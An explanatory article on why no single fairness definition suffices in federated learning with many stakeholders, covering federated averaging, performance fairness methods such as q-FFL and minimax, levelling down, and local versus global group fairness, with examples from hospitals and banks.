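# Why no single definition of fairness is enough in federated learning with many stakeholders

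## Federated learning between institutions and the people it affects

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, where the data were typed messages and photographs. Hospitals and banks have since taken an interest because privacy law or commercial caution stops them from copying patient files and payment histories into a common database, and few of them have enough data to train a good model alone.

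### One round of training

A model here is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, with a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a scan or a payment, into a prediction. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the predictions are on examples with known answers.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging. One round goes like this:

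1. The server chooses which clients will take part and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each client works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on its own data, makes that change, and repeats the step, often going through its whole dataset several times.
3. Each client sends its altered model back.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving each client a weight equal to its share of all the training examples. The average is the starting model for the next round.

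The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the engineers in charge stop it.

If client k holds nₖ of the n examples and returns parameters wₖ, the new shared model is the sum of (nₖ/n)·wₖ over all clients. McMahan and colleagues weight clients this way because they want to minimise f(w) = Σ (nₖ/n)·Fₖ(w), where Fₖ(w) is the average loss on client k's data. This is the same as the average loss over all the examples pooled together. If each client takes only one step on its full dataset before reporting back, the procedure exactly matches ordinary training on the pooled data. If clients take many steps, the match is no longer exact, but training took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in their experiments.

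Suppose three banks hold 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 transactions, and each bank's average loss is weighted by its share of all transactions. The weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A change to the model that raises the smallest bank's average loss by 0.5 adds 0.005 to the weighted total. The change still counts as an improvement if it lowers the largest bank's average loss by 0.006, which reduces the total by 0.0054. Because every transaction counts equally, a bank with more transactions has more influence on the result.

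Averaging the parameters of separately trained models can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged them. The average was much worse than either model when the two had started from different random parameters, but it did better than either on the full set of digits when they had started from the same ones. This is why every client receives the same model at the start of each round. Keeping the records with the clients does not guarantee secrecy, because with some simple text models an update reveals exactly which words a user typed.

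*Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) divides a federated learning project into seven stages: formulating the problem, choosing an initial model, selecting clients, training locally, aggregating the updates, evaluating the result, and deploying it, with rewards for participants in some projects. Client selection, local training and aggregation repeat in rounds. Before the rounds begin, somebody has decided what the model should predict and which errors count. In one of the paper's examples, a health model whose designers ignored regional differences in disease may serve some populations badly, even if the server averages the updates carefully.

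### Phones and banks

Researchers distinguish cross-device federated learning, where the clients are phones or sensors, from cross-silo federated learning, where they are organisations that each hold their own store, or silo, of data. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give typical sizes of 2 to 100 clients for the cross-silo setting and up to ten billion for the cross-device one. A phone joins when it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. It may take part in only one round, and 5% or more of the phones in any round drop out. A hospital can be identified and contacted individually, is almost always available, and can take part in every round. It can also negotiate terms, sign a contract and leave the collaboration.

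(Organisations sometimes hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might. That arrangement, vertical federated learning, needs other methods. Here the clients hold the same kind of record about different people.)

The settings also differ in who bears the consequences, which matters more for fairness than the number of clients. Google trains its phone keyboard on what people type, and the keyboard then suggests words to those same people. Each user is both a client and the person the model affects, so measuring the model's performance for each client comes close to measuring how it treats each person. When a bank is the client, the people affected are its customers, whom it uses the model to judge and who supplied the data without taking part in the training. Taik and colleagues draw this distinction and complain that much of the fairness literature misses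 it because a diagram of a server and its clients leaves out the customers.

### Who has something to lose

The word "stakeholder" does not always include the people a project affects. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects, most of them in healthcare and finance. They use the word for anyone involved in such a project: staff of the client organisations, developers of the software platforms, and researchers. That usage excludes patients. A discussion of fairness needs a wider one, which covers at least five kinds of party.

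The **institutions** pay for the engineering and staff time, and may get a model little better than one they could have trained alone. They can also lose a commercial advantage, since their data may improve a competitor's model. Kuo and colleagues report that the clients with the least or poorest data often stand to gain the most, so partnerships tend to form among organisations of similar size. Even then the partners are not equals; one interviewee described an "inner circle" of experienced members who lead and an outer circle who are happy to take part. Taik and colleagues point out that a security filter may also mistake updates from an honest institution with unusual data for an attack. The institution then loses its place in the training and perhaps its reputation.

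**Customers and patients** can be refused a loan, have the bank wrongly freeze a payment, or miss an early diagnosis. Their privacy is also at risk. They have no vote on the design and may not know the project exists.

**Staff** who work with the model, such as doctors and fraud analysts, have to act on its output and may have to answer for its mistakes. Kuo and colleagues describe a related problem in which engineers struggle to explain basic accuracy measures to the managers who decide whether to buy a system. An institution can therefore commit to a model whose faults its leaders cannot assess.

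The **server's operator** depends on the clients' trust. Every deployment Kuo and colleagues encountered had a single trusted coordinator, usually the client leading the consortium and sometimes a platform company. The coordinator brought in new members, arranged contracts, combined the updates and monitored the system. An interviewee from a financial firm recalled that outside clients wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. If the coordinator loses their trust, the network may well stop. All 21 interviewees said that legal contracts governed their projects, so the operator presumably faces legal risk too.

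**Regulators** answer to the public for decisions whose evidence is spread across institutions, and often across legal systems, so they can lose the ability to check those decisions. Several interviewees found collaboration difficult even between states or provinces of one country, because privacy laws differ.

### Unequal clients and a server that cannot see

Much of the conflict between these parties arises because clients differ in their data, resources and customers. Data heterogeneity means differences in the size, content or demographic make-up of clients' data, and Avent and colleagues sort these differences by kind. One client may have more data than another. It may also have different inputs, as a hospital with older patients does, or a different mix of outcomes, as a bank with more fraud does. The same outcome may look different from one client to another. The same input may also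 call for different answers, since a transfer that is routine at one bank can be a warning sign at another.

Differences between clients' data are less serious when they affect only the inputs, because the same rule still links input to answer everywhere and one shared model can in principle learn it. But if the same input calls for different answers at two clients, a single model cannot be right for both unless it has some way to tell them apart. Avent and colleagues suggest that each client may then need its own version of the model.

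Avent and colleagues observe that which hospital people attend is often related to their ethnicity or income. They see an opportunity for training across hospitals to include patients who are too rare at any one hospital for a model to learn from. This is a fairness argument for federated learning, but weighting hospitals by data size works against it. A small hospital that serves a minority population gets a small weight, and Taik and colleagues warn that the shared model will then drift toward the majority.

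The extent of the harm heterogeneity does in actual deployments is less certain than the volume of research on it suggests. Practitioners told Kuo and colleagues about differences as fine as how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye before a CT scan, but very few worried explicitly about the effect on the model's quality. They talked more about how much data each partner brought, and whether partners with little data would benefit unfairly. Kuo and colleagues add that outside simulations it is hard to show that a model did badly because of heterogeneity rather than something else.

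Resources are also unequal, in ways that vary by setting. Slow phones miss the deadline for a round, and the server discards their work. Institutions seldom have this problem because their datasets are often small; one interviewee spoke of dozens to low hundreds of records at each site. They lack skilled people and orderly data instead. Another interviewee said many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets. Some hospital IT departments refuse the access that an installation requires. A finance researcher expected the first major application in that field to come from two big banks, since a small firm has neither the data nor the standing to start one. So a model can miss a small institution's customers because the institution never joined, even if no server excluded them.

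It is hard to detect any of this from the server. The server receives parameters and perhaps a few summary scores, but by design it never receives raw records. According to Taik and colleagues, it typically lacks protected attributes (race, sex and other traits covered by discrimination law), results broken down by demographic group, and information about what happened to people after the model's decision. Some projects add secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives the server only the clients' combined update. A hospital that holds its patients' attributes can compute error rates by group, but the server then depends on what each hospital chooses to measure and report. Sometimes nobody has the information. Avent and colleagues mention medical image classifiers whose developers know nothing about the demographics of the people in the images.

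### Four cancer centres and thirteen banks

The Cancer AI Alliance shows how these roles are divided in a working collaboration. Its clients are four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* lists $40 million in funding and seven technology partners. According to Dana-Farber, the centres' de-identified records cover more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) described eight pilot projects the centres were running on the platform in March 2026.

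One of the pilots concerns cancer that has spread to the bones, where it causes fractures and compression of the spinal cord. Early radiation can prevent some of this damage. But up to half of patients with metastatic cancer develop bone metastases, too many to treat them all, so Clemens Grassberger of Fred Hutch is building a model to identify those at highest risk. He plans to try out models on Fred Hutch's own data, settle on one structure and send it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its records and returns the weights for merging, and the merged model goes back to the centres for further refinement. The centres then test it on the remaining 30%.

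Fred Hutch is both a client here and the alliance's coordinating centre (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance*, 2024), which fits the pattern Kuo and colleagues found. Its patients also influence the choice of model before any other centre's patients do. This isn't improper, and some centre has to go first. But the person with the most at stake is the patient whom the finished model ranks too low and whose spine then fractures. A test score for each centre would not show whether such patients came mostly from one group. All four centres are academic hospitals, so the data excludes people treated elsewhere.

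Banking is at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions, including a federated model for spotting anomalous payments. The model was trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. The published result covers a bank's first concern, catching fraud, but Swift gave no figure for honest payments wrongly flagged, which would matter to customers.

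*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) documents several definitions of fairness for federated learning projects. Three dominate the debate. Performance fairness concerns how well the model works for each institution, group fairness concerns how it treats demographic groups among the people it is used to assess, and collaborative fairness concerns what each institution receives for what it contributed. Taik and colleagues argue that none of the three is enough. Whether they are right depends on whom each definition protects and what happens to everyone else when a project satisfies it.

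## Performance fairness: a model that works equally well for every institution

If a fraud model classifies 95% of payments correctly at one bank and 70% at another, the second bank and its customers benefit much less from the same project. Performance fairness is meant to prevent such gaps. Researchers define it in two main ways, as low variation in results between clients or as the best possible result for the client the model serves worst. These definitions can rank the same pair of models differently.

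### Even results and the best worst case

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) calls one model fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across clients. It mostly measures uniformity by the variance of test accuracy. If client k has accuracy aₖ and the average over K clients is ā, the variance is (1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)², which is zero when every client gets the same accuracy. Clients' data differ too much for the variance to reach zero, so the paper aims to lower it while keeping average accuracy about the same.

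Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, began from a different worry. Weighting clients by data size, as federated averaging does, makes sense if the people who later use the model come in the same proportions. Often nobody knows whether they will. Mohri and colleagues therefore choose the model that does best under the least favourable mixture of clients:

minimise over w the maximum over λ of Σ λₖ·Fₖ(w)

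Here Fₖ(w) is client k's average loss, as before, and the λₖ are weights that add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so if any mixture is possible, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. The rule is then minimax over clients, which means making the highest loss as low as possible. Mohri and colleagues stated their fairness version for protected classes such as race or gender, but Li and colleagues and many others have since interpreted it as a rule about clients.

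In one of their examples, minimax raises one client's loss by more than it lowers the other's. Two clients have the same input. At the first, the right answer is always yes, and at the second, it is yes half the time, with no pattern. A shared model has to give both clients the same probability of yes. The model with the lowest average loss gives 0.75, for a loss of 0.288 at the first client and 0.837 at the second. The minimax model gives 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 at both. This lowers the second client's loss by 0.144 and raises the first client's by 0.405.

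Minimax also relies heavily on small datasets. If it is allowed to put all the weight on the smallest of the three banks, Mohri and colleagues' bound on the gap between measured and true loss is roughly as loose as if the project had only that bank's 10,000 transactions.

### Choosing how much weight a struggling client gets

Li and colleagues devised a formula that covers the ground between the plain average and minimax. Their method, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, minimises

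f_q(w) = Σ pₖ·Fₖ(w)^(q+1)/(q+1)

where pₖ is client k's usual weight and q is a number, zero or above, that the project sets. Suppose two clients have equal weight, and one model gives them losses of 0.1 and 0.3 while another gives both 0.21. At q = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, and the uneven model wins by 0.20 to 0.21. At q = 1 the losses are squared, and the uneven model scores 0.025 against 0.02205, so the even one wins.

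In q-FFL training, each client scales its update by its own loss raised to the power q, so at q = 1 a client with a loss of 0.3 gets three times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. As q grows, the largest loss dominates and the rule approaches minimax. With equal client weights, q = 1 penalises both the average loss and the variance, because the average of the squared losses equals the square of the average loss plus the variance. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) works out the link between q-FFL and methods that add an explicit variance penalty.

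On four datasets, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy by 45% on average and barely changed average accuracy. The best result was on a vehicle-sensor dataset, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% for the worst-served tenth of clients and fell from 95.7% to 94.0% for the best-served tenth. On synthetic data, however, average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.0%. No single value of q is correct, so Li and colleagues suggest training with several and choosing among the results.

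### Whose fault is a shortage of data?

A large hospital may object to accepting a worse model to help a small hospital. Gao, Yao and Wei (2023), in *Anti-Matthew FL*, reply that clients can have unequal data for historical or unavoidable social reasons. Taik and colleagues likewise note that data and computing power are scarcest among clients that serve minority populations or lack infrastructure. Gao and colleagues add that the disadvantage reinforces itself, because a hospital with a poorly fitting model makes worse diagnoses, which makes it harder to build up better data. They call this the Matthew effect, the sociological term for advantage that leads to more advantage.

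The argument for equal performance is strongest when the client represents people who had no say in the matter, such as the patients of a poor district's only hospital. It is much weaker for a firm that never put its records in order, but the variance formula treats the two cases alike. Poor results can also have causes other than a shortage of data. *FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that banks share customers, so their transfer networks overlap. On benchmark networks (not bank data), uneven overlap between clients was enough to produce large gaps in performance.

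### Levelling down

Suppose a model is correct in 95%, 90% and 70% of cases at three hospitals, and engineers replace it with one that is correct in 70% of cases at each. The variance in accuracy falls from 117 to zero. *FeDABoost* (2025) states the usual rule that the model with the lower variance is fairer, which makes the replacement perfectly fair. Yet the third hospital has gained nothing, and at the first the model now makes 30 mistakes per hundred cases instead of 5.

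Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, applied the objection to machine learning, though they wrote about demographic groups, not clients. In their cancer-screening example, developers first raise the detection rate for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. They then lower it for white patients to close the remaining gap, which causes more missed cancers and benefits no one. Mittelstadt and colleagues partly blame the habit of reporting only the size of a gap, which doesn't show whether results improved for the worse-off group or declined for the better-off group.

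Li and colleagues could fairly answer that they never proposed using variance alone. Kharaghani and colleagues include average loss in their definition. They compare only models whose average loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible, and define the fairest as the one with the lowest variance. This excludes the 70, 70, 70 model unless the tolerance is very large, but does not exclude milder cases, such as the second row here.

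| Accuracy at three hospitals (%) | Average | Variance | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 90, 70 | 85.0 | 117 | 70 |
| 90, 88, 70 | 82.7 | 81 | 70 |
| 70, 70, 70 | 70.0 | 0 | 70 |
| 71, 71, 71 | 71.0 | 0 | 71 |

The worst hospital gets 70% in each of the first three rows, so minimax ranks them equally. Pareto efficiency breaks the tie. A model is Pareto efficient if no other available model is better for one client and worse for none, and on that test the first row beats the second and third. Minimax still ranks the last row above the first, because the worst-off hospital gains a point there, even though the others lose 24 and 19. This isn't levelling down, because one hospital gains. A strict defender of the worst-off would accept it, but most hospital managers presumably would not.

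A moderate q avoids both outcomes. The q-FFL total rises whenever any client's loss does, so pure levelling down never improves it. If error rates stand in for losses, q-FFL also ranks accuracies of 95, 90 and 70 above three 71s until q passes about 31. Gao and colleagues object that q-FFL does not guarantee a Pareto-efficient model. An exact minimum of the formula would be Pareto efficient, but training a large network seldom finds one. Their method limits how far each client's loss may differ from the average, then searches for a model that is Pareto efficient among the models within that limit. A tight limit would exclude the first row from the search.

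Mittelstadt and colleagues would set a minimum instead. A project might require 80% accuracy at every hospital. This directs effort to the third hospital and does not reward reducing accuracy at the other two. But 80% may not be achievable with the third hospital's data.

### Does evenness have to cost accuracy?

Levelling down has also appeared in experiments. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) compared eleven training methods on image datasets split among 100 simulated clients. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, agnostic federated learning had the smallest spread between clients in all six settings. But its accuracy ranged from 5.64% to 14.55%, while the best method in each setting reached between 18.33% and 36.47%. Even the worst-served tenth of clients, whom minimax is meant to protect, did worse than under plain federated averaging. *CRAFT* (2026) reports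 the same problem with federated averaging on CIFAR-100, where clients' results looked even because most were near zero.

The fault seems to lie in the training, not the minimax definition. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing images, agnostic federated learning raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients from about 30% to 45% in one of the most uneven settings. Also, only 5 or 10 of the 100 clients took part in each round, and Kharaghani and colleagues note that the method works best with few clients. It might work better for four hospitals that take part in every round.

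Zhou and colleagues hold that fairness inevitably lowers the model's usefulness for some advantaged clients. The *FedPCD* results suggest that this depends on a project's starting point. The server computes the usual average update and checks whether it would bring every participating client a minimum of progress. If it wouldn't, the server makes the smallest change of direction that would. The server also stores recent updates from absent clients. On CIFAR-10, with the most uneven data and 5% of clients in each round, overall accuracy rose from 48% under federated averaging to 72%, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients rose from 19% to 53%. Much of the unfairness evidently came from poor training, which can be fixed without making the model worse for any client. But better training of a single model would not remove the conflict in Mohri and colleagues' yes-or-no example.

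It is unclear how far any of this applies to banks and hospitals. Healthcare is the most common motivation for papers on performance fairness, but Taik and colleagues found only five that tested their methods on data from a specific field.

### A separate model for each client

The rules so far assume that every client uses the same model, whereas personalisation lets each client adapt the shared model to its own data. In Ditto, a 2021 method that is now a standard baseline, each client trains its own model while keeping it close to the shared one. In the yes-or-no example, full personalisation ends the conflict. The first client's model always answers yes and has a loss of zero, and the second client's model gives even odds and has a loss of 0.693. These are the lowest losses either client can reach, but they are further apart than under the shared model with the lowest average loss.

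So personalised models can give every client the best result its data allow and still fail a test of equal performance. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, conclude that equal loss is the wrong target for a shared model. They compare each client's loss with the loss of the best model it could train alone, and try to even out the differences. In the example, a shared model that gives yes a probability of 0.8 would do this, leaving each client 0.223 worse off than on its own. This approach works well for a client whose cases are inherently unpredictable. It is less suitable for a client with few records, because the best model that client could train alone may also be bad. Keeping the shared model's loss close to that of a bad model does little to help the client, and the moral case was that the others should make up for its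 shortage of data.

Results for personalised methods are mixed. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports Jain's index, which equals 1 when all clients have the same accuracy. The index is the square of the sum of the clients' accuracies, divided by the number of clients times the sum of the squared accuracies. On skin-lesion images, federated averaging scored 0.945, Ditto 0.951 and the paper's own method 0.958, while a method that sorts clients into clusters scored 0.873. On Kvasir, another medical dataset, federated averaging scored 0.999 and every other method scored lower. These differences are larger than they look, since even three clients with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70% would score 0.984.

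Large pretrained models may make performance less equal across clients. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "fairness collapse", in which personalisation adapts a model to the way most users phrase their requests and so widens the gaps between clients. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) found that such models widened the gap between the average and the worst-served client on a news-sorting task when the clients' data differed most. The result comes from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the effect.

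*Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) calls fairness across clients "not applicable" to a method that produces no shared model. That seems too strict, since the accuracy of whatever model a hospital uses affects its patients, and accuracy can still be compared across hospitals. But the comparison can mislead. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) points out that if a client's test data contain only one kind of outcome, a model that always predicts it gets a perfect score. A small bank with no recorded fraud, for example, would give a perfect score to a model that never flags anything. The paper instead scores the model on the client's kinds of outcome using everyone's test data. Banks that cannot pool records would have to run the model at each site and add up the counts.

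### Customers and contributions

*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) sorts definitions of fairness by whose interests they serve, and lists performance fairness as mainly serving the clients, which here are the banks. This definition considers customers only through their bank's overall score. An accuracy of 90% is an average over all of a bank's customers, and it would be the same if nearly all the mistakes fell on one group. Performance fairness also ignores what each bank contributed. The bank with 10,000 transactions has the same claim to an accurate model as the bank with 900,000, and so does a bank whose updates did not improve the shared model.

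## Group fairness: equal treatment of demographic groups, within each institution and across all of them

Group fairness compares groups of people instead of institutions. It requires a model's decisions or errors to differ between demographic groups by no more than a stated amount. Researchers call the trait that separates the groups, such as sex or race, the sensitive attribute. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) found 48 works on the subject, the earliest from 2020, and listed six common criteria. Three of them account for most of the experiments described below.

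### Three criteria and one set of loan applicants

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model approves a loan and Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay it. Z is 0 or 1, depending on which of two groups the applicant belongs to.

- Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1).
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, Z=1).
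- Equalised odds requires the same among those who would repay and among those who would not: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, Z=1) for y = 1 and y = 0.

Projects rarely demand exact equality. They set a tolerance ε and accept any model whose gap is no larger.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans. In both groups the model approves three-quarters of the people who would repay and a quarter of those who would not.

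| | Would repay | Approved and would repay | Approved and would default | Approval rate | Share of approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 60 | 5 | 65% | 92% |
| Men | 60 | 45 | 10 | 55% | 82% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 10 percentage points. A perfect model would miss it by 20, because it would approve 80 women and 60 men. To close that gap, the bank would have to refuse women who would repay or lend to men who would not.

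Salazar and colleagues note that demographic parity is often criticised for ignoring individual merit, and often defended as suitable when the aim is equal representation or correcting systemic bias. The defence is somewhat persuasive in lending, where one group's poorer repayment record may reflect the worse terms that lenders gave it. Demographic parity is also the easiest of the three to check, because a bank knows whom it approved but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

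None of the three criteria sets a minimum for quality, so a model that refuses everybody satisfies all of them. This is an extreme case of levelling down.

### Equal error rates or equal meaning

The last column of the table shows a further gap. An approved woman is a safer borrower than an approved man, so approval does not mean the same thing in the two groups. A criterion called predictive parity requires these shares to match. If p is the share of a group that would repay (its base rate), t the approval rate among people who would repay and f the approval rate among those who would not, then the share of approved applicants who repay is

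p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If a model approves some qualified and some unqualified people, the share of approved people who are qualified rises with the base rate p. Two groups with the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f but different base rates therefore cannot have the same share. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used this relation to show that predictive parity, which requires equal shares, conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ.

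Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 80% repay, and likewise for every other score. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, the average calibrated score must differ between the groups among people who would repay, among people who would not, or among both.

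Competing fairness criteria partly serve different stakeholders. Salazar and colleagues associate equal opportunity and equalised odds with the people whom the model assesses, since applicants who would repay want the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A lender has more reason to care about the share of approved applicants who repay, because that determines its losses. Better engineering can reduce this conflict but cannot remove it while base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. A contract that promises only "group fairness" therefore does not settle which criterion the model must meet.

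### Two banks and two answers

A federated learning project can measure the gap between women and men within each client's population (local group fairness) or across all clients' populations pooled together (global group fairness). This choice does not arise when one bank trains on its own records. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out how local and global fairness are related.

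They measure disparity by how much a decision reveals about the applicant's sex. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z;Ŷ) = Σ P(z,ŷ)·log₂[P(z,ŷ) / (P(z)·P(ŷ))]

The sum runs over both groups and both decisions, and it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. If there are equal numbers of women and men, its maximum is 1 bit, which means the applicant's sex can be inferred from the decision with certainty. Local disparity, I(Z;Ŷ|S), where S is the client, is the average of the clients' own disparities, weighted by their shares of the data. A bank with 1% of the records could therefore discriminate completely and add only 0.01 bits to local disparity.

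Suppose two banks of equal size use the same model. Applicants are 90% women at the first bank and 90% men at the second. The model refuses everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Within each bank, women and men have the same approval rate, so local disparity is zero. Across both banks, though, 90% of men get a loan and 10% of women do. Seeing the decision reduces an observer's uncertainty about an applicant's sex from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the global disparity is 0.53 bits.

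A model can also have local disparity without global disparity. Suppose two banks have the same number of applicants, half of them women and half men, and the model approves only the men at the first bank and only the women at the second. Overall, half the women and half the men get loans, so global disparity is zero. But each bank's decisions depend entirely on sex, so local disparity is 1 bit, the maximum.

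The second case is a strong objection to checking global fairness alone, since a woman whom one bank refuses for being a woman gains nothing when another bank lends to a different woman. The first case is harder to judge. Neither bank's own records show anything wrong, so only someone who can combine the counts would notice the gap. Whether the gap is unjust depends on why the first bank rejected all its applicants. The pattern would satisfy a global test of equal opportunity if they really could not repay, but not if the model had learned to mark down their neighbourhood.

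### When one form guarantees the other

Hamman and Dutta explain these cases by splitting disparity into three parts, none of which can be negative. Unique disparity is what the decision reveals about sex and the client does not. Redundant disparity is what the decision and the client both reveal. In the first example, an approval and an application to the second bank each suggest that the applicant is a man. Masked disparity is visible only to someone who knows both the decision and the client. The parts add up in two ways:

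global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

| What the model does | Unique | Redundant | Masked | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only men at both banks (equal numbers of women and men at each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Approves everyone at the mostly male bank and nobody at the other | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Approves only men at one bank and only women at the other (equal numbers at each) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

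Their theorems follow from the two sums. A model with no local disparity has no global disparity if and only if its redundant disparity is zero. Redundant disparity is certain to be zero when every client has the same mix of women and men, but a hospital cannot arrange this because it cannot change who lives nearby. In the other direction, a globally fair model is locally fair only if its masked disparity is zero. Hamman and Dutta also state that local disparity stays below global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. That condition is stricter than necessary, since subtracting one sum from the other shows that local disparity is no larger than global disparity whenever masked disparity is no larger than redundant disparity.

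One possible remedy is for every bank to treat women and men alike and for all banks to approve the same share of applicants. Global fairness then follows, because an applicant's chances no longer depend on sex or on the choice of bank. Equal approval rates across banks are not enough alone, since the model that approves only men at both banks also approves half the applicants at each. However, under this remedy a bank with riskier applicants must approve the same share of them as its partners do.

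Hamman and Dutta tested the decomposition on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When women made up about the same share of both clients, unique disparity was high and the local and global tests largely agreed. As the shares moved apart, unique disparity fell, and redundant and masked disparity rose. They also computed the highest accuracy any method could reach under given limits on local and global disparity. Where redundant disparity dominated, tightening the global limit lowered this maximum, while tightening the local limit had almost no effect. Where masked disparity dominated, it was the local limit that reduced accuracy.

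### What each form costs in accuracy

*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures these losses in accuracy on trained models. The clients first train an ordinary model by federated averaging. Each client then calculates how often each combination of prediction and true answer occurs in each group, and sends these proportions to the server. The server solves a linear program to find the rates of correct prediction that maximise accuracy while keeping the gaps between groups within set limits. To reach its assigned rates, each client uses the model's prediction for each person with a certain probability and otherwise gives a fixed answer, so two identical applicants can get different decisions.

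They tried the method on three tasks:

- income, on the Adult records, with people who have a PhD as one client, everyone else as the other, and sex as the sensitive attribute;
- public health insurance, with the 50 US states as clients and race as the attribute;
- skin images with four possible diagnoses, with five age bands as clients and sex as the attribute.

The gaps below are in percentage points, and the local gap is an average over clients.

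| Task and criterion | Form enforced | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity | None | 28.7 | 22.6 | 84.5 |
| | Local | 4.4 | 2.3 | 81.0 |
| | Global | 15.5 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| | Both | 3.9 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| Insurance, equal opportunity | None | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8 |
| | Local | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5 |
| | Global | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6 |
| | Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4 |
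| Skin images, equalised odds | None | 42.1 | 19.8 | 75.4 |
| | Local | 11.6 | 16.1 | 69.5 |
| | Global | 24.1 | 4.8 | 74.9 |
| | Both | 11.3 | 5.6 | 69.4 |

For income and insurance, local and global fairness reduced accuracy by about the same amount. For skin images, local fairness reduced it by 5.9 points and global fairness by only 0.5. In all three tasks, adding global fairness to a project that already enforced local fairness lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 points or less. Projects that enforced only global fairness still had large local gaps. In the insurance task, the national gap narrowed, but the average gap within states rose from 10.3 to 16.3 points and treatment became less equal inside many states.

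The method's target was a gap of at most 1 point, but the gaps in the skin-image results were far larger. One client may also have a much larger gap than the others, which would not be visible in the averages.

Narrowing both gaps reduces accuracy more when clients are less alike. Duan and colleagues divided the skin images among five clients in three ways. Cutting both gaps from 30 points to 5 reduced accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when 40% of every client's patients were women, by 7.9% when the share ranged from 20% to 60% across clients, and by 8.1% when it ranged from 10% to 90%.

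Protecting privacy can reduce fairness. The proportions that clients send could reveal something about individuals, so Duan and colleagues tested adding random noise to these figures. On the income task, the strongest noise raised the local gap from 1.9 to 7.6 points and the global gap from 1.5 to 7.2, while accuracy hardly changed.

Other methods could lose less accuracy than these figures show, because this one only mixes a trained model's predictions with fixed answers. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the form of the most accurate classifier that meets both local and global fairness limits, and gives two ways to approximate it. One adjusts a trained model's probabilities, and the other changes the training so that the penalty for each kind of mistake depends on the person's group and client.

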